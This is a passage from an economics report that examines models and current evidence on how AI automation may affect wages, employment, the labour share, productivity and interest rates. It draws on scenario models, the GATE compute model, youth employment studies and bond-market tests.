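A range shows the uncertainty about one parameter but can hide how parameters interact. The three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues differ in seven inputs. Three values for each input give 2,187 possible combinations, and the named scenarios cover only three of them. The extreme scenario combines faster progress, more automation without people and fewer new tasks, although these need not occur together. When one test in the previous section mixed values from different scenarios, labour income fell although GDP rose.

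A range of parameter values also reflects what its author considered possible. Korinek and colleagues vary the supply of capital widely but keep σ at 0.5, even though they cite estimates above and below 1.

### Finding the point at which a conclusion reverses

Modellers can also ask how far a number would have to move before the conclusion changed. This is often easier to answer than what the number is. Korinek and colleagues give an approximate formula for the capital supply elasticity above which AI raises the average wage:

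threshold ≈ [0.4 − σ + ψ × ((1 − n)/a − (1 − σ))] / 0.6

Here 0.4 and 0.6 are the initial capital and labour shares, ψ is the share of AI use in which AI works alone, n is the number of new tasks per automated task, and a is the gain per task in logarithms. The threshold rises when AI displaces more people and falls when it saves more on each task.

The formula is accurate only for small changes, so it is least reliable in the extreme scenario, where accuracy matters most. For the substantial scenario, the formula gives 1.3, while solving the equations exactly, with workers free to change jobs, gives 1.7. For the extreme scenario, the formula gives 1.0 and the exact answer is 2.1.

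The next table shows how the exact threshold in the substantial scenario depends on the number of new tasks:

| New tasks per automated task | When this ratio applied | Average wage rises if the capital supply elasticity is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2.7 |
| 0.25 | – | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 1987–2017 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1947–87 | any value |

If new tasks appeared as readily as they did after the Second World War, the average wage would rise even with a fixed capital stock. If no new tasks appeared, the chosen elasticity of 3 would be only just enough for this to happen.

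This method works well when the evidence lies clearly on one side of the threshold, which is not the case here. Moll and his co-authors' long-run value is equivalent to about 6, but they note that much of the evidence points to a less elastic supply. Korinek and colleagues say their value of 3 is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They justify it partly by pointing out that companies can build computing capacity within a year or two. With a threshold of 2.1, economists cannot be confident that the average wage would rise in the extreme scenario.

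### Tying automation to computing power

GATE replaces the assumed spread of automation with a technical forecast. Its name stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, and it works as a loop:

1. Investment pays for more computers and for research that improves chips and algorithms.
2. Developers use part of the computing power to train AI systems. More training lets AI do a larger share of tasks.
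3. The rest of the computing power runs the trained systems as "digital workers", which raise output.
4. Part of the extra output pays for further investment.

The crucial parameter is the amount of training computation at which AI could do every task. *GATE* sets it at 10^36.5 operations, adjusted for better algorithms. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 operations. In the model, once computation passes a lower threshold, each tenfold increase makes about another 15 percent of tasks automatable.

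Neither number comes from economic data. Erdil and colleagues took the computation required for full automation from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who based it on comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. Their range runs from 10³³ to 10⁴¹, a factor of 100 million. If computation grows tenfold every two years, in line with the trend they cite, crossing that range would take 16 years. Including better algorithms at their past pace of improvement would shorten this to about nine years, which is still far too wide a range for choosing between scenarios for 2030.

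Other inputs are similarly uncertain. Erdil and colleagues call the limit on improvements in algorithms highly speculative, and their appendix gives the default as 10,000 in one place and 100,000 in another. They assume that machines can do 10 percent of tasks at the start, partly because Acemoglu and Restrepo found a 10 percent change in task content between 1987 and 2017. But that figure measures a change over time, not the share of tasks that machines can do at the start.

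GATE's inputs are carefully documented, but its results fit the present badly. The podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* reports that the model's default settings produce world growth of 23 percent in 2027. In its announcement of *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI acknowledged that the model immediately allocates an unrealistic 20 percent of world output to AI, and advised against treating its results as precise predictions. In a later article, Epoch AI put the model's optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, compared with the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate project. Actual spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking was 1.4 percent of US GDP in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

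This gap does not by itself prove the model wrong, because GATE calculates what an ideal planner would invest to maximize people's welfare. In its basic version, the planner knows exactly how much computation full automation requires. Real investors do not know this and cannot capture all the benefits. Epoch AI took the result partly as a sign that the world may be investing too little. But a model that allows for almost any difference between ideal and actual investment is hard to test against investment data. In its report on its work in 2025, Epoch AI still listed calibrating GATE with real-world data as future work.

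The economist Ben Golub raised another problem in a review published by Epoch AI. GATE holds the degree of substitution between tasks constant, but the way people and AI work together would probably change a great deal as AI improved. An AI system that now handles routine work for an experienced employee might later supervise or replace that employee. Golub suspects that many of the model's qualitative predictions could change if substitution varied over time or between parts of the economy. He also asked for a fuller discussion of new tasks, which the model leaves out.

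Linking automation to computing power lets researchers correct this part of a model early, because they can observe training runs and test AI systems long before the effects appear in employment statistics. GATE offers little else for studying labour markets. It assumes that displaced workers either move to other tasks at once or leave work for good, and it does not calculate wages. To study wages and job changes, researchers would have to put GATE's automation path into another model, whose results would depend just as much as before on borrowed and assumed numbers for new tasks, job changes and pay.

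## What current data can and cannot tell apart

Korinek and colleagues use an estimate that AI is involved in only 1.4 percent of all work in the United States in mid-2026. All three of their scenarios start from this figure and diverge mainly after 2027. Today's statistics can therefore be the same whether AI remains a modest technology or soon automates most work.

Suppose AI's share of all work levels off at about 4 percent in one economy but doubles every year in another. With the gain per task from the substantial scenario, Hulten's theorem gives these effects on productivity:

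| Years from now | Share of work, levelling off | Productivity gain | Share of work, doubling | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 percent | 0.38 percent | 1.4 percent | 0.38 percent |
| 1 | 2.4 percent | 0.65 percent | 2.8 percent | 0.76 percent |
| 2 | 3.3 percent | 0.89 percent | 5.6 percent | 1.51 percent |
| 3 | 3.8 percent | 1.03 percent | 11.2 percent | 3.02 percent |

After one year, the two economies differ by about a tenth of a percent of output, which is smaller than many ordinary revisions to the growth figures. The difference becomes obvious only in the third year.

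Data on how firms use AI are just as ambiguous. Between February and April 2026, the Banque de France surveyed French firms with at least 20 employees (Genre and Parpais, 2026). About 67 percent used generative AI, and 31 percent of those users had already seen productivity gains. The other users may never see any, or they may still be reorganising their work.

Rising wages would not settle the matter either, because in the small task economy they rose for a while before they collapsed.

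### What each kind of model predicts

The models differ more in the combination of changes they predict than in any single figure:

| Kind of model | Early signs | What else could cause them |
|---|---|---|
| Automation with plentiful capital | Labour share falls, average wage rises, return to capital stays the same | Higher mark-ups during ordinary growth |
| Automation with scarce capital | Labour share falls, return to capital rises, average wage stalls or falls | Any large investment boom |
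| Automation with slow job changes | Pay or employment in exposed occupations falls behind other occupations | A slump in office work after too much hiring |
| Weak demand | Spending falls short of what the economy can produce, and hiring weakens everywhere | An ordinary recession |
| Self-accelerating research | Productivity growth rises year after year | Recovery from a slump, at least for a few years |

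So far, economists have mostly studied exposed occupations, where effects should appear before they are large enough to change national totals.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the American payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers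 show no comparable gap.

A French study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, covers people starting and leaving permanent jobs in more than 1,500 occupations from January 2019 to March 2026. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that exposed occupations now hire about 75,000 fewer people aged 21 to 29 on permanent contracts each year. The gap between exposed and other occupations shrinks with age, as in the American data.

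Statistics Canada reached a different conclusion from labour force surveys covering 2006 to August 2026. It found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased job losses, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Young people's hiring rate actually fell more in the jobs that AI affects least:

| Young workers | Jobs most exposed to AI | Jobs least exposed |
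|---|---|---|
| US employment since November 2022 | down 11 percent | up 10 percent |
| French permanent hires since November 2022 | down 28 percent | down 7.5 percent |
| French permanent contracts ended since November 2022 | down 23 percent | down 6 percent |
| Canadian hiring rate, 2022 to 2026 | from 3.2 to 3.0 percent | from 4.0 to 3.3 percent |

The "least exposed" column includes three of the five American groups. The Canadian study counts jobs as exposed only if AI seems likely to replace workers rather than help them.

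The French figures show how hiring can fall sharply while employment barely changes. If an exposed occupation used to have 100 young people starting and 100 leaving per period, it now has 72 starting and 77 leaving, so it loses five workers rather than the 28 it would have lost if departures had not also fallen. Bergeaud and colleagues also find that total employment in firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from employment in other firms. Firms may be hiring less because AI does some of the work, or because fewer employees leave and there are fewer jobs to fill.

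### Rival explanations for the gap

Soon after Brynjolfsson and colleagues published their first results in August 2025, critics proposed other causes. Economists at Google blamed interest rates (Fortune, 2026). Firms may also have hired too many people during the pandemic. In Canada, the hiring rate in coding-intensive jobs rose above 5 percent around 2020 and 2021, then fell to 2.5 percent in 2022 and 1.9 percent in 2026.

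Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. Interest rates also do not explain why the gap is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mostly helps workers.

But they acknowledge three weaknesses. Exposed and other occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they control for education, although AI may affect educated workers because of the kind of knowledge they have. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and the ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. They call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

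Research by the Bank of Canada supports part of both accounts. Since 2019, unemployed people in highly exposed occupations have found jobs more slowly relative to others, while the rates at which people lose or leave jobs have stayed similar. That fits a slowdown in hiring, but the measurement starts three years before ChatGPT's release.

The size of the gap also raises doubt about whether AI caused all of it. If young people in exposed jobs make up 3 percent of American workers, a 19 percent shortfall in their employment equals about 0.7 percent of total employment. If AI works alone in half of the 1.4 percent of work that involves it, it also does about 0.7 percent of all work. AI could therefore explain the whole shortfall only if almost all the displacement fell on these young workers, or if firms stopped hiring them before AI could do their work. Both are possible, since employers find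 it easier to leave an entry-level job unfilled than to dismiss experienced staff.

Experienced workers may soon be affected too. *AI and employment* (Gibson, 2026) describes a report of falling vacancies in the occupations most at risk, including for jobs that require several years' experience. Vacancies are a less reliable measure than payroll records, because firms can advertise jobs they do not intend to fill.

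### Why broad measures show little

In October 2026, the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*. The lab also tracks changes in the mix of occupations. Its researchers wrote in a 2025 Brookings article that large-scale automation should reduce the number of people in the jobs most at risk.

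This is good evidence against mass displacement but a weak test of the Stanford result, because a loss equal to 0.7 percent of employment, spread over many occupations, would barely change the overall mix. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find no widespread displacement. In their sample, employment grew by about 6 percent overall and by 4 percent in the most exposed occupations.

Studies of recent graduates differ in a similar way. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, compared American graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers. They found no jump, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Graduates' unemployment was almost two percentage points higher when they included people who wanted a job but were not looking, but it still did not increase significantly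 in 2026.

The US Census Bureau working paper *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) compares graduates by field of study. Those from the most exposed fields initially had employment rates 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 percent lower, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. These losses may not be visible in the unemployment rate for all graduates, because only some graduates come from exposed fields and a programmer who takes a job in a shop is not unemployed.

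### Whether pay or employment adjusts

In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, how quickly pay adjusts determines whether cognitive workers mainly lose pay or jobs. Current evidence is mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment changed but base pay did not, which is what a model with rigid wages predicts.

Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, find the opposite in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do. After 2023, real wage growth fell by 6.7 percent in highly exposed occupations relative to others, with no detectable effect on employment. The fall was 24.3 percent for service workers, while top earners saw no significant change.

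Such a large effect on service workers is hard to believe when AI did so little of the economy's work. Low-wage workers' pay had also risen unusually fast after the pandemic, so its growth might have slowed anyway. The payroll study has better data on individual workers, but it measures base pay at firms that survived throughout the period, so it could miss losses among people who moved to lower-paying employers.

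Better pay data would help modellers choose a value for wage rigidity. The data would be much less useful for predicting how far automation will go, because all three scenarios are compatible with either rigid or flexible wages.

### How often job-seekers change occupation

Job changes could show whether demand is moving from cognitive work to other occupations. The next table shows what share of the unemployed people who find a job switch between cognitive and other occupations. It starts from the 2010–19 figures and applies the formulas behind Korinek and colleagues' search discount:

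| | Leaving cognitive work | Entering cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–19 | 19 percent | 11 percent |
| Hiring in other occupations doubles relative to cognitive ones | 32 percent | 6 percent |
| Searching outside one's own group becomes half as effective | 11 percent | 6 percent |

If AI reduces demand for cognitive work, the share of workers leaving it should rise and the share entering it should fall. If changing occupation simply becomes harder, both shares should fall. Economists can calculate these shares from household surveys without deciding how exposed each occupation is to AI. But the shares leave out young people looking for their first job, who seem to be the most affected so far.

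### Unemployment, productivity and the labour share

American unemployment was 4.1 percent in October 2026. The modest scenario gives 3.9 percent for 2030 and the substantial one 4.6 percent, so the current rate favours neither. Recessions and recoveries routinely move unemployment by more than the 0.7-point gap between them. In September 2026, *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* (Berger, 2026) reported mounting evidence that the labour market's recovery was gaining momentum. Such a recovery could hide job losses from AI, while a recession could make them look larger than they are.

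Productivity statistics are also inconclusive. If AI has raised productivity by 0.38 percent in total, as the first table implies, it has added about a tenth of a percentage point a year since late 2022. Productivity growth often changes by more than a percentage point from one year to the next, so a single year of strong or weak growth would be little evidence for or against rapid automation.

New York Fed economists found that the labour share of American businesses has fallen to about 55 percent since 2000. Automation models predict such a decline, but most of it came before generative AI. If AI does 0.7 percent of work on its own, it has lowered the labour share by less than half a percentage point so far.

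The labour share can fall without any automation. Suppose a firm sells goods for $100 and pays $60 in wages. If it raises its prices by 5 percent and sells as much as before, its labour share falls to 57 percent. The share falls about as far if the firm keeps its prices and replaces $3 of wages with payments for machines. Weaker unions can also reduce the share by lowering wages while output stays the same. The measured share also depends on how much of self-employed people's income statisticians count as wages.

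To tell whether automation or higher mark-ups lowered the labour share, economists need to know how firms' spending and profits changed. After automation, firms should spend more on machines and software, and the labour share should fall most in the tasks those machines do. Higher mark-ups should raise profits without requiring more equipment. AI could cause both automation and higher mark-ups if a few suppliers charged high prices for it.

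The return to capital would help show whether capital is plentiful or scarce, but in the substantial scenario it rises by only half a percentage point by 2030. Rental prices for computer chips respond sooner. The higher price of Nvidia's H100 chip shows that compute was scarce in mid-2026, but it does not show whether the demand came from profitable automation or from investors' hopes.

Weak demand should reduce hiring in all occupations, including those AI cannot affect. The fall in youth hiring in Canada looks more like this pattern than like AI directly replacing workers. But Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the Statistics Canada study, also points to US tariffs, changes in immigration and rapid population growth. To attribute the weak demand to AI, economists would need evidence that income had moved from workers to owners and that the owners were neither spending it nor using it to finance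 investment.

### Nordhaus's tests for accelerating growth

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for whether the economy is nearing a "singularity", a point after which computers and AI make growth accelerate sharply. In the paper's model, this happens if information technology substitutes for other inputs well enough (an elasticity of substitution above 1) that its share of income grows as it becomes cheaper.

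If an economic singularity were approaching, productivity growth should accelerate, capital's share of income should rise, and the capital stock should grow faster than output, with computers and software making up more of that stock. Wages should also grow faster, because workers remain scarce while capital becomes plentiful. Households should spend a rising share of their budgets on information goods. Most of the tests for these signs were negative, and Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

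Later figures are still mixed. Capital's share of business income has risen, so that test is positive, but the rise has many possible causes, as described above. The share going to computers has fallen since 2000, which counts against an elasticity above 1. The boom in data centres could reverse that fall, but the reversal would last only if the equipment earned enough to justify replacing it.

These tests work best if growth speeds up gradually and the same equations continue to describe the economy. They could miss a sudden change in what machines can do. If AI became able to do most research, the old elasticity might no longer apply, and the change would appear in productivity data only after firms had used the results. The wage test is also specific to Nordhaus's model. In Korinek and Suh's model, growth can take off while wages collapse, so slow wage growth would not be evidence against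 a takeoff.

### What expert forecasts add

Forecasters can assign probabilities to outcomes for which the scenarios give none. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, started a panel that regularly asks several hundred AI experts, economists and experienced forecasters about AI. By repeating questions that have clear answers, researchers can measure who was right and whether experts change their minds when new evidence arrives.

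The institute's earlier results are a reason for caution. In a 2022 tournament, it asked participants for the probability that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The average answer was 8.6 percent among AI experts and 2.3 percent among "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. One surprise does not prove that all the forecasts were too cautious, but participants also underestimated progress on several other AI tests.

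Predicting wages is harder still, because a forecaster has to judge both what AI will do and how the economy, including the supply of capital, will respond. Economists also often base their forecasts on the models described here, so a forecast that agrees with a model is not independent evidence for it. Surveys of the public have the same limitation. The open letter that economists published in July 2026 is evidence that they are concerned, but not that any of their models is accurate.

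### What interest rates reveal

Investors have money at stake, so their expectations may be more informative than answers to a survey. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish have argued that real interest rates should rise if investors expect AI to transform the economy. In the standard model,

r = ρ + γg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ measures impatience, g is expected growth in consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more. People who expect AI to cause human extinction also have less reason to save. A rise in rates would therefore not show which of the two investors expected.

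The next table shows how much a 30-year real interest rate would rise if investors thought that consumption growth might jump from 2 to 10 percent a year after ten years. It sets γ at 1:

| Probability that growth jumps | Rise in the 30-year rate |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.3 percentage points |
| 50 percent | 1.7 percentage points |
| 100 percent | 5.3 percentage points |

Interest rates respond weakly to a small probability of rapid growth because a bond's payment is worth little to someone who has become rich, so the bond's price mostly reflects the futures in which growth stays slow. Government borrowing or a change in inflation risk could easily move rates by 0.3 percentage points.

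The New York Fed's economists put the real natural rate of interest at about 1 percent, far below its level before 2000. This suggests that investors are not confident of explosive growth, but they may still see a 10 percent chance of it. Automation can also lower the natural rate, as in Fornaro and Wolf's model.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025) studied how American bond yields moved around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard model, that means investors either expected slower consumption growth or saw extreme outcomes, good or bad, as less likely. There were few releases, and other news also moved yields in those weeks.
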